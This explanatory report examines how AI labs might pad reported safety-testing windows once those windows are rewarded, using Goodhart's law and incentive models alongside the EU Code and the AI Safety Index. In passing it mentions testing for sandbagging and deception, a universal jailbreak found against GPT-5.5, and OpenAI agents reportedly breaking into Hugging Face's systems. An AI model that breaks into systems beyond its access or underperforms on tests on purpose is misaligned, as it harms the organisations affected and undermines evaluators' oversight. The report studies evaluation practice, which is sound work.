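# How AI labs could inflate safety-testing time once it is measured, and which measures resist it

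## What is a testing window, and who counts its days?

Before an AI company releases a new model, its staff and usually some outside specialists test what the model can do and how well its safeguards work. The testing window is the period before release when these evaluators have access to the model. Since 2025, journalists, regulators and safety organisations have all put figures on its length, and a long window has come to be seen as a sign of care. But there is no common rule for which days the window starts and ends, so two people can give very different lengths for the same testing.

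### The tests and the testers

Most of the testing concerns severe harm. Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission (2025) released in July 2025, must examine four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and the manipulation of people's beliefs and behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, examines similar risks as well as effects on society, such as whether chatbots give people safe advice.

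OpenAI's guidance on third-party evaluations distinguishes three kinds of claim that an evaluation can support: what a model can do, how well a safeguard withstands attack, and how models compare under equal conditions. Claims about capability are hard to test because a failed test proves little. The model may lack the ability, or the tester may have given it a poor prompt, the wrong tools or too few attempts. Getting a model to show the most it can do is called elicitation.

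The *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly grading of AI companies by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, gives examples of what this involves. For its cyber tests of GPT-5.5, OpenAI gave the model Linux machines with hacking tools already installed and ran it sixteen times on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver has to break into a system and find a hidden string. Meta allowed its model Muse Spark up to thirty attempts at a challenge. Several companies also tested "helpful-only" versions of their models, which lack the training to refuse dangerous requests, because a refusal can hide an ability. This testing takes computing power and skilled people as well as days.

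Company staff do the core of the work. At member companies of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, internal teams typically assess a model's dangerous capabilities in one stage and the measures meant to contain them in another (Frontier Model Forum, 2025). External evaluators, which in this report means any organisations outside the lab that test its models, can support either stage. GPT-5.5 had several, according to the Future of Life Institute. SecureBio tested its biological capabilities and Irregular tested its cyber capabilities. Apollo Research tested for strategic deception, including "sandbagging", which is deliberate underperformance in a test. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, also tested the model, and Gray Swan and FAR.AI looked for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards.

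### The model under test, and the terms for counting

A model keeps changing while people test it. Developers save versions, called checkpoints, during training. The release candidate is the version, with its settings and safeguards, that the lab intends to release. An external evaluator may get checkpoints, the release candidate, or both. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside assessors of GPT-5.5 had early checkpoints as well as the final launch candidates.

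Even the last version tested may differ from the one the public gets. When the Institute asked companies about this separately, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Z.ai said they had released the same version that went through the final round of safety evaluations. Google DeepMind said it had made very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro between that round and release through fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of data after the main training run. Changes that small may not matter, but outsiders have to rely on the company's description of their size.

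When a lab releases a model, it reports its tests and safeguards in a system card, which Google calls a model card. The card often includes findings from outside evaluators, but the lab chooses which ones. OpenAI, for example, told the Institute that it has the final say over what goes into its system cards.

"Release" here means release to the public, and by then a company's own employees may have been using the model widely for some time. OpenAI reported that external testing ended only after broad internal deployment had begun, while Meta reported the opposite order. A testing window that runs up to the public launch can therefore look long enough to a customer even if the testing came too late for the risks that arise inside the company.

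Nominal duration is the length of the testing window that a lab, an evaluator or an index reports. Effective testing time is the part of the window in which evaluators were actually testing a model equivalent to the one released. Padding is anything that adds to nominal duration without adding to effective testing time. A lab can pad its window without bad intent, for example by giving early access as a courtesy to a team that is busy elsewhere. No documented case of a lab stretching a window on purpose has come to light.

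### "Just days": the Financial Times report

On 11 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply cut the time it allowed for safety tests. Investing.com's summary, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), attributes the report to eight people familiar with the matter, who said staff and outside groups had recently had "just days" to evaluate new models. Testers had six months for GPT-4, released in 2023, while some recent windows lasted less than a week, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. One current tester called the practice reckless.

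Besides shorter testing times, the sources described fewer resources and less thorough processes. City AM mentions researchers inside OpenAI who said the company no longer tested rigorously for risks such as help with biological weapons. Time was easier to fit in a headline, and Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025), published the same day, reduced the complaint to a cut from months to days.

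Anyone can see that six months of testing is longer than six days, but judging whether a biological evaluation was any good takes a specialist, and usually access to material that the lab keeps private.

The figures are valuable because they come from people inside the process, but they are recollections and therefore imprecise. A tester who says "just days" might be counting from first access to any version of the model or from the arrival of the release candidate. The comparison also relies on a single older model, GPT-4, whose six months may have been unusually generous. Teams that reuse tests from earlier models can also get through more in a week than teams that have to invent them. A few days may still be too short, but the ratio between six months and six days doesn't measure the difference in how much testing was done.

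When the publication Obsolete asked OpenAI about the story a week later, the company pointed to its updated Preparedness Framework, its policy for assessing severe risks and guarding against them. Answering a question about days by citing procedure is fair in principle, since the days are supposed to stand for procedure, but outsiders have trouble checking that procedure, and perhaps insiders do too. A former employee wrote to Obsolete that the details of safety procedures had been so compartmentalised that it was hard to tell what the company had promised and whether anyone had done it.

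In this case, testers gave the count to a newspaper. The count ended at release but had no fixed start. OpenAI's reputation was at stake, though nothing formal depended on the count.

### Twenty business days: the EU Code

Three months later, a number appeared in a regulatory text, the Code of Practice. The Code is voluntary. In a statement on a Future of Life Institute website, the experts who chaired the drafting of its Safety and Security chapter describe the Code as a tool that providers of general-purpose models can use to comply with the EU's AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test their most advanced models, and thinks it may indicate what norms will develop elsewhere.

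In Appendix 3.4, the European Commission has signatories give model evaluation teams time to "competently design and/or adapt, debug, execute, and analyse" their evaluations. The appropriate amount of time depends on the risk, the method and how new the method is. For example, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods.

Each of the four tasks takes time. A team has to design a test or adapt an old one, since a test that an earlier model passed every time is no use for measuring a stronger one. It has to debug the test because a software fault can make a capable model look weak. Running the test may involve repeating long tasks many times. And someone has to go through the results to see whether the model failed because it lacked the ability, refused or had a broken tool.

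Time is one of several things on the Appendix's list, and the drafters plainly did not expect it to do the job alone. Signatories also owe evaluation teams:

- access to the model, which can include its internal activations, its raw outputs and its chain of thought (the text in which a model reasons before it answers), as well as the version with the fewest safety mitigations;
- information, such as the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a user types anything), relevant training data and earlier test results;
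- computing budgets large enough for long runs, parallel runs and re-runs;
- adequate staffing, and engineering support to find the bugs and refusals that would make a model seem less capable than it is.

The 20 days are less useful if any of these is missing. A team with no budget for re-runs may finish in a week and spend the other three weeks waiting.

The 20 days seem to run from when a team begins preparing its tests until it has understood the results, because the list of tasks begins with design and ends with analysis. An evaluator can do a fair part of that work without the model. The Appendix does not tie the period to the day access begins or require anyone to keep a record of the days. The 20 days apply to evaluation teams in general, most of which are internal. They also apply to external evaluators because the next section, Appendix 3.5, has those evaluators work to the same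 Appendix.

The number is not a strict minimum either. The words "at least" appear in an example that covers "most" risks and methods, so a provider that allowed 12 days for a routine test could argue that the method was an old one. The count still matters, because a signatory has promised adequate time and uses the Code to show that it complies with the law. That gives the figure more weight than a newspaper story can, even if a regulator would have to argue about what was appropriate in a given case. Parts of the scheme were still undecided in June 2026, when the European Commission's AI Office was asking experts, in its *Call for participants* (2026), how independent and how well qualified an external evaluator should have to be.

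Evaluators have also begun to write down terms of their own. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of independent evaluation organisations, chose its public launch in San Diego for the release of a standard for independent evaluations, as Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum* announced. That standard is AEF-1. (Transluce is a nonprofit research lab in San Francisco and hosted the launch.)

New state laws in the United States do not address the length of testing. California, New York and Illinois have passed acts requiring large developers to summarise, when they deploy a new model, the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved. The Future of Life Institute lists this requirement alongside its own indicator on external testing. A developer could presumably meet it by naming its evaluators and what they tested, without giving any dates.

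### The longest continuous access: the AI Safety Index

In its survey, the Future of Life Institute asks each company for the longest period an external evaluator had continuous access to its model for testing before deployment. Companies choose from five answers: more than five weeks, more than three, more than two, more than one, or less than one.

The answers below come from the grading sheet for the winter 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index and from the July 2026 edition, which included the same question. The last column shows each company's July grade for Risk Assessment, the part of the Index that covers external testing.

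| Company | Winter 2025 | July 2026 | Risk Assessment, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | over 2 and up to 3 weeks (GPT-5) | over 2 and up to 3 weeks (GPT-5.5) | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | over 3 and up to 5 weeks (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | over 2 and up to 3 weeks (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | C+ |
| xAI | over 5 weeks (Grok-4), no evaluator named | no survey returned | D- |
| Anthropic | no duration shown | no duration shown | C+ |
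| Meta | no duration shown | no duration shown | D+ |
| Z.ai | no duration shown | no external testing commissioned | F |

For this question, the testing window starts when an evaluator gets access and ends when that access ends or is interrupted, or at release at the latest. The company counts the days. The Institute says that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume their reports are truthful.

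The question is about the longest access that any one evaluator had, so the answer doesn't show how long the others had. The winter sheet lists nine outside testers for GPT-5. If one of them had access for seventeen days and the other eight for two days each, OpenAI's answer would be the same as if all nine had seventeen. Nothing suggests that access was actually this uneven.

The brackets are also wide. Google DeepMind dropped by one bracket between the two editions, which could mean a cut of anywhere from one day (22 days to 21) to nearly three weeks (35 days to 15). OpenAI stayed in the same bracket, but it is not certain which model its latest answer describes. The questionnaire printed in the July edition still lists GPT-5 as the company's model, while the grading sheet files the answer under GPT-5.5. OpenAI's other answers in the same part discuss GPT-5.5, so the sheet is probably right,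 but the outdated heading still makes the unchanged bracket weak evidence.

The question is also about access to a model, not use of it. In the same survey, OpenAI mentions that METR, a nonprofit that measures how well models work on their own, had early access to GPT-5.5 but chose not to evaluate it directly, for lack of capacity. A lab that took the question literally could report a period like that as its answer. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also all reported that evaluators had usage limits, though higher ones than ordinary customers, so a day of access is not a fixed amount of testing.

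xAI's winter answer is the hardest to interpret. It was the longest window in the table, and it came without the name of anyone who had used it. The answer may well be true. But a reader cannot ask the evaluator what it received or when, and that leaves the figure with no support except the company that benefits from it.

There is little sign that reporting a longer testing window earns a lab a better grade. Duration is one piece of evidence for one indicator, pre-deployment external safety testing, which the Future of Life Institute judges by how comprehensive the evaluations were, how deep the access went and how freely the evaluators could work. That indicator is one of six in Risk Assessment, which is one of six domains that the Institute averages into an overall grade. If reviewers weighted everything equally, the indicator would make up one thirty-sixth of the overall grade, and duration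 only part of that. Reviewers choose their own weights, so nobody can give the exact effect.

The grades are consistent with this. In July, Anthropic gave no testing duration and got the same C+ for Risk Assessment as the two companies that gave one. The Institute attributed OpenAI's lead in that domain to its broader set of evaluations and the variety of its external testing, not to the length of that testing. Google DeepMind reported a shorter window than in the winter and kept its overall C. xAI had a window of five weeks or more in the winter edition and got an overall D. Six companies over two editions are too few to settle whether duration affects grades, and a reviewer may have marked a company down for a short window without saying so. Still, a company that wanted a better grade from this Index would do well to start with something other than its number of testing days.

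### One evaluation, several figures

The EU's example can't be compared directly with the Index answers, because the Code's period includes preparation and analysis, which the Institute's question leaves out. Three weeks contain fifteen business days, so according to their July answers, neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind gave any outside evaluator 20 business days of unbroken access, but this does not show that either fell short of the Code.

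An invented example shows the difference. An evaluator starts designing its tests on Monday 18 May. On 1 June the lab gives it access to a checkpoint, which the evaluator works on until Friday 12 June, when the lab withdraws it to make changes. The lab provides the release candidate on 22 June. The evaluator tests it for five days, loses access on 26 June, and spends the next Monday and Tuesday on analysis. The lab releases the model on Wednesday 1 July.

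The length of the testing window depends on how it is counted. It was 30 days from first access to release, and a lab could truthfully say so in its system card. The longest continuous access was 12 days, which is "more than one week" on the Institute's form. The evaluator had 27 working days when counted by the tasks in the EU Code, well above the Code's example. A tester could also truthfully tell a journalist that the team had 5 days with the real model.

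Effective testing time in this case is five working days, or fifteen if the first checkpoint was already equivalent to the released model. Which number is right depends on what the lab changed in mid-June, and that can't be worked out from the other figures. If the lab had opened access on 18 May, while the evaluator was still writing its tests, the thirty days would have become 44 without any more testing.

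Labs so far get only modest rewards for reporting a high number: some protection from bad headlines, an argument that they comply with European rules, and a small part of a grade. The rewards could grow if regulators, customers or investors began to rely on the figure. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure tends to become less useful once it becomes a target. If the law applies to testing windows, the number of days will indicate less about a lab's care as the lab gains more from reporting a high one.

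## Why would the figure stop tracking careful testing once it is rewarded?

A count of testing days is informative if evaluators generally do more testing when they have more days. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) compare short and long access windows. They explicitly assume that an evaluator's staffing stays constant, so longer access means more expert hours. For example, three people working eight-hour days put in 240 hours over ten working days and 480 over twenty.

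Extra hours let evaluators test more thoroughly. According to Charnock and colleagues, a team with one to three weeks can try basic prompts and public benchmarks, but it will often find only the obvious weaknesses and usually has no time to design new tests or re-run the ones that failed. With more than 20 business days, a team can build tests for the particular model and repeat them often enough to trust the statistics. The external evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had one week.

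But the calculation only works if the same three people stay. If an evaluator gets twenty days instead of ten and sends two of the three to work on another company's launch, the longer window contains 160 hours of work, fewer than the shorter one. Testers also need a model close to the one the lab will release, but Charnock and colleagues warn that a model may change significantly during a 20-business-day window.

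The figure also tracks careful testing only if an hour produces about as much testing in one window as in another, which depends on computing budgets, depth of access and software. When the Financial Times reported that testing times had shrunk, OpenAI pointed to efficiency gains from automated testing, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. That explanation is reasonable but hard for outsiders to check.

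These conditions probably hold well enough while nobody rewards the number of days, because a lab then has little reason to give evaluators a long window except to get testing done. But the lab decides most of the terms. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes external evaluators as working without uniform rules and depending on the companies they assess. Once a lab benefits from each reported day, it has a reason to lengthen the window even if the hours of testing don't increase.

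### Four ways for the link to break

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms by which a measure can stop tracking the goal behind it. In the paper's setup, a regulator, meaning anyone who acts on the measure, cares about a goal but can observe only a proxy for it. Here the goal is careful testing and the proxy is the nominal duration of testing.

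The simplest mechanism, regressional Goodhart, needs no reaction from the lab. Any imperfect measure contains noise, so selecting the highest values also selects for noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing a basketball team by height alone. A testing window may be long because a shortage of computing power delayed the launch. Suppose labs do ten days of real testing on average, and chance events like this make reported figures vary as much as real differences in testing do. Under the usual bell-curve assumptions, a lab that reports twenty days has done about fifteen. A reader can correct for this by discounting unusually long windows.

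Extremal Goodhart is harder to correct for, because it concerns values outside the range in which anyone has observed the relationship between days and careful testing. Evaluators know roughly what a second or third week adds, since many have had to do without it. They know much less about a fifth month. By then a team may have run out of useful tests, or the lab may have trained the model so much further that the early results no longer apply. The relationship could be strong up to some length and close to zero after it.

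In causal Goodhart, the regulator's own action breaks the link between a measure and what it is meant to indicate. Suppose careful labs have tended both to allow long testing windows and to staff them well, so length and quality go together because both come from the lab's care. If a rule makes every lab allow twenty days, it lengthens the windows without making labs more careful, and a twenty-day window is no longer a sign of good staffing. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes the same problem in training AI systems. If informative answers tend to be long, training that rewards length can lead to longer answers that are no better.

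Adversarial Goodhart involves a second party with goals of its own. Manheim and Garrabrant retell the story, possibly a legend, that British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect the reward, which the authorities hadn't considered. A lab would be doing something similar if it left access open while its evaluator was busy elsewhere in order to report more days. A lab could also improve its figure by selective reporting alone, for instance by publishing the length of testing windows only for models that had long ones.

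Regressional error already affects the published figures. The extremal problem will matter if labs start to report testing windows of several months, and the causal problem will matter if regulators impose a length. People who worry about labs gaming the number usually have the adversarial variant in mind, which is still a prediction.

### What happens to the work nobody counts

Once testing time is rewarded, a lab can give evaluators more real days but put less into each one. The figure can then stop tracking careful testing even if the lab hasn't padded it.

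Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, analysed the economics of this problem for a worker with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. One example is a school that pays teachers by their students' test scores. The scores cover basic skills but miss curiosity, creative thinking and much of a student's ability to write and speak. If the two kinds of teaching compete for a teacher's time, paying by scores moves effort towards basic skills and away from the rest. A fixed salary can then be the better contract, even when the tests measure basic skills perfectly.

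Anyone can count the days spent on safety testing, but it is harder to measure other parts of the work, such as elicitation, help from the lab's engineers when a test breaks, and the time senior staff spend on the results. A lab with a small support team may have to choose between keeping access running for a fourth week and fixing the faults that made the model fail in the second week.

Holmstrom and Milgrom give a formula for the best reward in this situation. When the measurement is exact, it comes to

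B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ is the value of one more unit of the measured task, and B₂ is the value of one more unit of the unmeasured one. The C terms describe how the cost of each task rises, and their ratio is the amount of unmeasured work lost for each extra unit of measured work. Suppose, as an invented example, that an extra testing day is worth 4 and a unit of depth (better elicitation, say) is worth 6. If each extra day removes half a unit of depth, the best reward per day is 4 − 3 = 1, much less than the day's own value. If each extra day removes 0.8 units, the best reward is 4 − 4.8 = −0.8, so it would be better to discourage long testing windows than to reward them.

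The ratio can also be negative, meaning that doing more of one task makes the other easier. The formula then gives a reward above 4. Testing may well work this way in some cases. An evaluator who knows it will have a month can spend the first week building good tools, which improve all the later tests. When doing more of one task makes the other neither easier nor harder, rewarding one has no effect on the other. The multitask result is therefore a reason for concern when tasks compete for the same people and money, and whether length and depth compete in this way probably differs from lab to lab.

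Holmstrom and Milgrom also note that commercial building contracts often include incentives to finish on time, while home remodelling contracts rarely do, although delays are common and can be miserable for the owner. They explain that commercial buyers can specify and monitor the quality of the work, so a builder can't easily save time by doing it badly. By the same reasoning, rewarding testing days is safer when someone also checks what happens on those days.

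### A lab that both tests and pads

How a reward could affect testing and padding together is easier to see in a small calculation. All the numbers in it are invented and the units are arbitrary. A lab chooses e days of real testing and g padded days. Its payoff is

30 ln(1 + e) − 5e − 0.1g² + b(e + g)

The first term is the lab's own benefit from testing, such as avoiding an embarrassing failure after release. The logarithm makes each further day worth less than the one before. Each real day reduces the lab's payoff by 5, for staff and the delay to the launch. Padding reduces it very little at first, because the lab can open access early without moving the launch date, but the reduction grows as the padding becomes more awkward to arrange and explain. The reward for each reported day is b, and whoever gives it sees only the total, e + g.

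With no reward, b is 0. One more real day of testing brings the lab 30/(1 + e) and costs 5, so the lab stops when these are equal, at e = 5. Padding would add a cost and no benefit, so the lab reports five days, all real.

A reward reduces the net cost of a real day from 5 to 5 − b. The lab now tests until 30/(1 + e) = 5 − b, which gives

e = 30/(5 − b) − 1

If a lab has padded its testing time by g days, it loses 0.2g and gains b by adding one more. It therefore pads until 0.2g = b, or g = 5b. When b is 2, the lab does nine days of real testing, adds ten padded days and reports nineteen.

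So the lab both tests more and pads more. The figure rises by fourteen days, of which four are real testing and ten are padding. The padding doesn't mean that the reward failed, because real testing has nearly doubled. Real testing increases because the benefits and drawbacks of a sixth day were already almost equal for the lab, so even a small reward is enough to change its decision.

The share of reported days that are real changes with the reward, b. At b = 1 the lab does 6.5 real days and reports 11.5, a share of 57%, compared with 47% at b = 2 and 48% at b = 3. The share stops falling because the invented cost function assigns very little cost to real days as b rises. As b approaches 5, the formula would have the lab test forever. That is a flaw in the function, not evidence about labs.

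Two other assumptions matter more. One, built into the first four terms, is that the lab can move its launch date. If investors or a planned event have already fixed the date, and no more real testing fits in before it, the lab stays at five real days of testing but still adds ten padded ones. It reports fifteen days, and the reward has increased only the padding.

The calculation also counts every real day as equally good and assumes that rewarding testing or padding doesn't draw effort from the other, which is the independent case in Holmstrom and Milgrom's analysis. If the lab gets from five days to nine by spreading its people more thinly, the gain can disappear. Nine days at 56% of the original staffing provide about as many expert hours as five days at full staffing. If staffing falls below that, the longer window makes testing worse even if every day in it is real.

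### How much weight should a reader give the number?

Padding misleads readers mainly when labs pad by different amounts. If every lab added ten days, a reader who knew this could subtract ten from each figure and compare the labs as before.

We can compare the lab in the calculation, Lab A, with a Lab B that cares somewhat more about testing and finds padding harder, perhaps because its evaluators publish their own dates. In Lab B's payoff, the 30 becomes 36 and the 0.1 becomes 0.5. With no reward, Lab B tests for 6.2 days and Lab A for 5, so the figures rank them correctly. With a reward of 2 per day, Lab B tests for 11 days and pads by 2, so it reports 13. Lab A tests for 9 days and pads by 10, so it reports 19. Both labs now test more than they did without the reward, but a reader who compares the figures will wrongly conclude that Lab A is more careful.

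Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, studied how a reader should respond to data that people can manipulate. In their model, the number someone reports is what they would have reported anyway plus some manipulation. The manipulation grows with the weight the reader gives the number and with the person's skill or interest in gaming it. Because people differ in that skill or interest, a high number may come from a high true value or from more manipulation, and the reader can't tell which. This problem gets worse as the reader gives the number more weight.

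In Frankel and Kartik's numerical example, the right weight on the number is 1 if nobody manipulates it. A reader who keeps using that weight after people begin to respond makes errors at least as large, on average, as someone who ignores the number. A reader who keeps adjusting the weight ends up at about 0.68, which is the best weight for the data people produce in response to it. Frankel and Kartik show that a lower weight, about 0.59, is better still, because it reduces the manipulation and makes the number more informative. By their formula, the average squared error is 1 for a reader who ignores the number, 0.32 at a weight of 0.68 and 0.29 at a weight of 0.59, so a weight of 0.68 already gives most of the benefit.

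The last step is also hard to keep to. Once people have responded to a weight of 0.59, the data they produce would justify a weight of 0.74, so the reader is always tempted to rely on the number more. An organisation that publishes an index can resist this by fixing its weights in advance, but journalists, customers and investors can't coordinate to do the same. Frankel and Kartik make a similar point about college admission tests. When many colleges compete, each will use the scores in whatever way looks best to it, and admissions become less accurate overall.

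Frankel and Kartik's advice depends on what the reader wants. They assume that manipulation produces nothing useful and that the reader only wants an accurate picture. Much of the related theory makes the same simplification, as *On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve* (2022) notes, although some of it also allows people to respond by really improving. A regulator may care more about getting labs to test than about ranking them correctly. Frankel and Kartik accept that their result can then reverse, because a higher weight gives people more reason to make an effort. In the calculation above, a regulator who wanted more testing would prefer b = 2 to b = 0, even though it makes the figures less accurate.

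### A minimum instead of a ranking

A regulator could also drop the reward and require labs to report at least twenty days of testing. The EU Code uses twenty days in an example, but this hypothetical rule is stricter and simpler than the Code.

Left to itself, Lab A would test for five days, so the rule forces it to find fifteen more. It could pad all fifteen, but the last padded days would be expensive, while the sixth real day costs the lab almost nothing on balance. It therefore uses some of each. With g = 20 − e, replacing a padded day with a real one saves 0.2(20 − e), and the lab keeps doing so until

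30/(1 + e) + 0.2(20 − e) = 5

This simplifies to e² + 6e − 145 = 0, which gives e ≈ 9.4. Lab A reports twenty days, of which about 9.4 are real and 10.6 are padding. The table compares this with the earlier results for both labs.

| | No reward or rule | Reward of 2 per reported day | Minimum of 20 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A | 5 real, reports 5 | 9 real, reports 19 | 9.4 real, reports 20 |
| Lab B | 6.2 real, reports 6.2 | 11 real, reports 13 | 17 real, reports 20 |

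For Lab A, the minimum has about the same effect as a reward of 2.1 per day that stops at day twenty. Lab B, which finds padding difficult, meets most of the requirement with real testing. Neither lab gains from reporting more than twenty days. A lab that would have tested for twenty-five days anyway is unaffected by the rule.

A ranking has no such stopping point. If customers prefer whichever lab reports the longest window, Lab B has a reason to go from thirteen days to twenty, and Lab A then has a reason to exceed twenty. Some of the extra days would be real testing, but the lab that can add days most easily has the advantage. A ranking also rewards labs for how they compare with one another, and differences in padding distort that comparison most.

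A minimum hides differences between labs. Lab A and Lab B both report twenty days, although one has done almost twice as much testing as the other, so a reader learns only that both have complied.

A minimum also depends more than a reward does on padding being difficult. Suppose padding cost Lab A a fifth as much as before. Under the reward of 2 per day, the lab would report an absurd fifty-nine days but would still do nine days of real testing, because each real day still earns the reward. Under the minimum, real testing would fall to about 5.8 days, because padding would be the cheaper way to reach twenty. If padding were free, the minimum would produce no extra testing at all.

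The rule also needs a penalty, because complying makes Lab A about 17 units worse off, and the lab would ignore a smaller fine.

Even so, the calculation leaves out an argument for a fixed minimum. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, says in Mint's *The AI researchers pushing computers to launch nightmare scenarios* that without hard constraints, a company can easily talk itself into cutting tests short to keep up with its rivals. A minimum takes that decision away from people under pressure to launch.

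*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes requiring a lab to wait a set number of calendar days before its own staff can use a new model for anything except safety testing. The wait might start at ten days and rise to as many as ninety. It would begin when the lab gives an auditor a hash, a short digital fingerprint of the exact version, so that the lab couldn't start the clock with one version and use another. But calendar days pass whether or not anyone is testing, and the hash alone wouldn't prevent idle time. The post also mentions ending the wait when the lab has met some condition, which would remove the reward for letting time pass.

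### When watching helps and when it harms

Tracking the number of testing days is most likely to help when labs are testing very little and could easily do more. If a lab has given evaluators three days, two more are likely to be useful because the obvious tests are still unfinished. Tracking helps more if launch dates can move, the time is hard to pad, and evaluators keep the same staff and support throughout. Public attention to short testing periods may also give people inside a lab more leverage when they ask for more time.

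A lab would also gain less from padding its number of days if readers looked at other evidence that only real testing could improve. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents To Invest Effort Strategically?* (2018) gives the example of a platform that ranks restaurants. A restaurant can buy good reviews or pay people to check in, but better food improves both its rating and its popularity. A platform that looks at both gives the restaurant more reason to improve the food.

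Measuring testing time does harm if labs lengthen the testing window but test less thoroughly, or if readers treat the figure as a reason to skip other checks. In the calculation, Lab A is safer with nine days of testing than with five, but the public could end up less protected than before if a regulator sees a figure of nineteen days and decides not to ask what the evaluators found. Padding also uses up the time of external evaluators, who have to arrange access and keep it secure even when they have nobody free to run tests.

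The effect of rewarding the figure also depends on how easily labs can add very large amounts of padding. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing a measure further becomes useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it becomes harmful. They prove that which form applies depends on how often the gap between measure and goal is extremely large. Applied loosely to testing, this suggests that the figure would lose its value gradually if padding never exceeded a few days. If a few labs could add months, the longest testing windows would mostly belong to the labs that padded most, and choosing a lab by its window could be worse than choosing at random.

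The contrast between real and padded days is open to objection because it treats testing as real only when evaluators have a model equivalent to the released one. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version come too late for some of the most serious risks. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo Research argues that final-version testing couldn't have caught that problem because it arose much earlier in development. If so, a week with an early version may be more useful than another week with the final one, even though it adds nothing to effective testing time for the release. The number of days therefore can't show whether a lab that gives evaluators early access is padding its window or doing some of its most useful testing.

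## How can an early or weak checkpoint lengthen the window?

If a testing window is counted from first access, it starts when an evaluator receives any version of the model, so sharing an early checkpoint can add days to it. Suppose a lab plans to launch on a Monday and won't have a release candidate until the Tuesday before. To report more than a few days of testing, it can delay the launch, stop training sooner or give the evaluator an earlier checkpoint. Sharing a checkpoint is much easier than the other two because the lab already has one.

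The evaluator then starts work on the early checkpoint while the lab keeps training, perhaps swapping in newer versions. The release candidate arrives near the end of the window, or after the evaluator has finished. On launch day, the lab counts from the day it first shared any version, which gives a figure of several weeks. A lab that shares early versions only to get early feedback gets the same figure.

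*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, collects the access dates that labs and evaluators have published. Miclchen used an AI model for the research and spot-checked the results. According to the entry on GPT-4o, between early March and late June 2024 OpenAI's red-teamers (people who attack a model to find its weaknesses) had versions of the model from various stages of training. That period lasted almost four months, but more than a month of it came after the model's launch on 13 May, and OpenAI did not state how long any one tester had access.

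Releasing two models together can also lengthen the measured window if the evaluator gets one of them earlier. METR received OpenAI's o1-mini on 28 August 2024 and the larger o1-preview on 3 September, and it stopped testing both on 9 September, three days before their launch. Counted from first access to release, the window for the pair was 15 days, but METR had only six days to test o1-preview.

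Asking a lab whether it released the version it tested only partly solves the problem, because the question may cover only the last round of testing. In the winter survey, xAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had released the same version of Grok-4 that went through the final round of safety evaluations. It also reported more than five weeks of external access. Both answers could be true even if evaluators had spent the first four weeks on a different version. Nothing indicates that this happened at xAI.

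### What can change before release

Further training, the most obvious difference between a checkpoint and the released model, doesn't make a model steadily better at everything. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes tests of several versions from different points in training, some with safety training and some without. Some versions did better on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tests, and others on cyber or autonomy tests. Anthropic therefore included every version's scores in its capability assessment, and many of its dangerous-capability results come from whichever version scored highest. An outside evaluator with a single early checkpoint can't do that, so its results may be too low in one area and too high in another.

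A model can also become more capable without further training if someone improves its scaffold, the software that lets it use tools and work through a task in steps. METR tested GPT-4.5 in a scaffold optimised for a different model, o1. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025) treats the company's own dangerous-capability results as a lower bound, because different scaffolding, more prompting, further fine-tuning or longer runs might reveal more capability.

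Reasoning effort, meaning how much text a model may produce while working on a problem, has a similar effect. When AISI tested GPT-5.5, it allowed up to 50 million tokens (fragments of words) per attempt on its narrower cyber tasks and 100 million on simulated networks. According to OpenAI, performance was still rising at those limits. Claude Opus 4.6 has four effort settings, from low to max. If a lab adds a higher setting after an evaluator has finished, the evaluator's scores may understate what the product on sale can do, even if the underlying model is the same.

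Safeguards can change within days. AISI took six hours of expert work to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a single attack that got harmful answers to every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the version it gave AISI had a configuration fault, so AISI couldn't verify whether the final safeguards worked. OpenAI reports that they blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak from its separate external red-teaming campaigns, which is reassuring but doesn't replace verification by AISI. AISI's earlier work was valuable because it led to the updates, but customers can't use it to judge how well the updated safeguards hold.

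### How a weaker version can hide a dangerous ability

An attack on one of AISI's simulated networks requires 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours. GPT-5.5 completed it in one of ten attempts, while its predecessor, GPT-5.4, never did. Long tasks like this are sensitive to small improvements because a single failed step can end the attempt. OpenAI makes the same point about biology experiments, where errors compound. It expects a marked change in capability once the success rate per step passes a fairly high threshold.

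To see how large the effect can be, we can make the simplifying assumptions that all 32 steps are independent and have the same chance of success, and that one failure ends the attempt.

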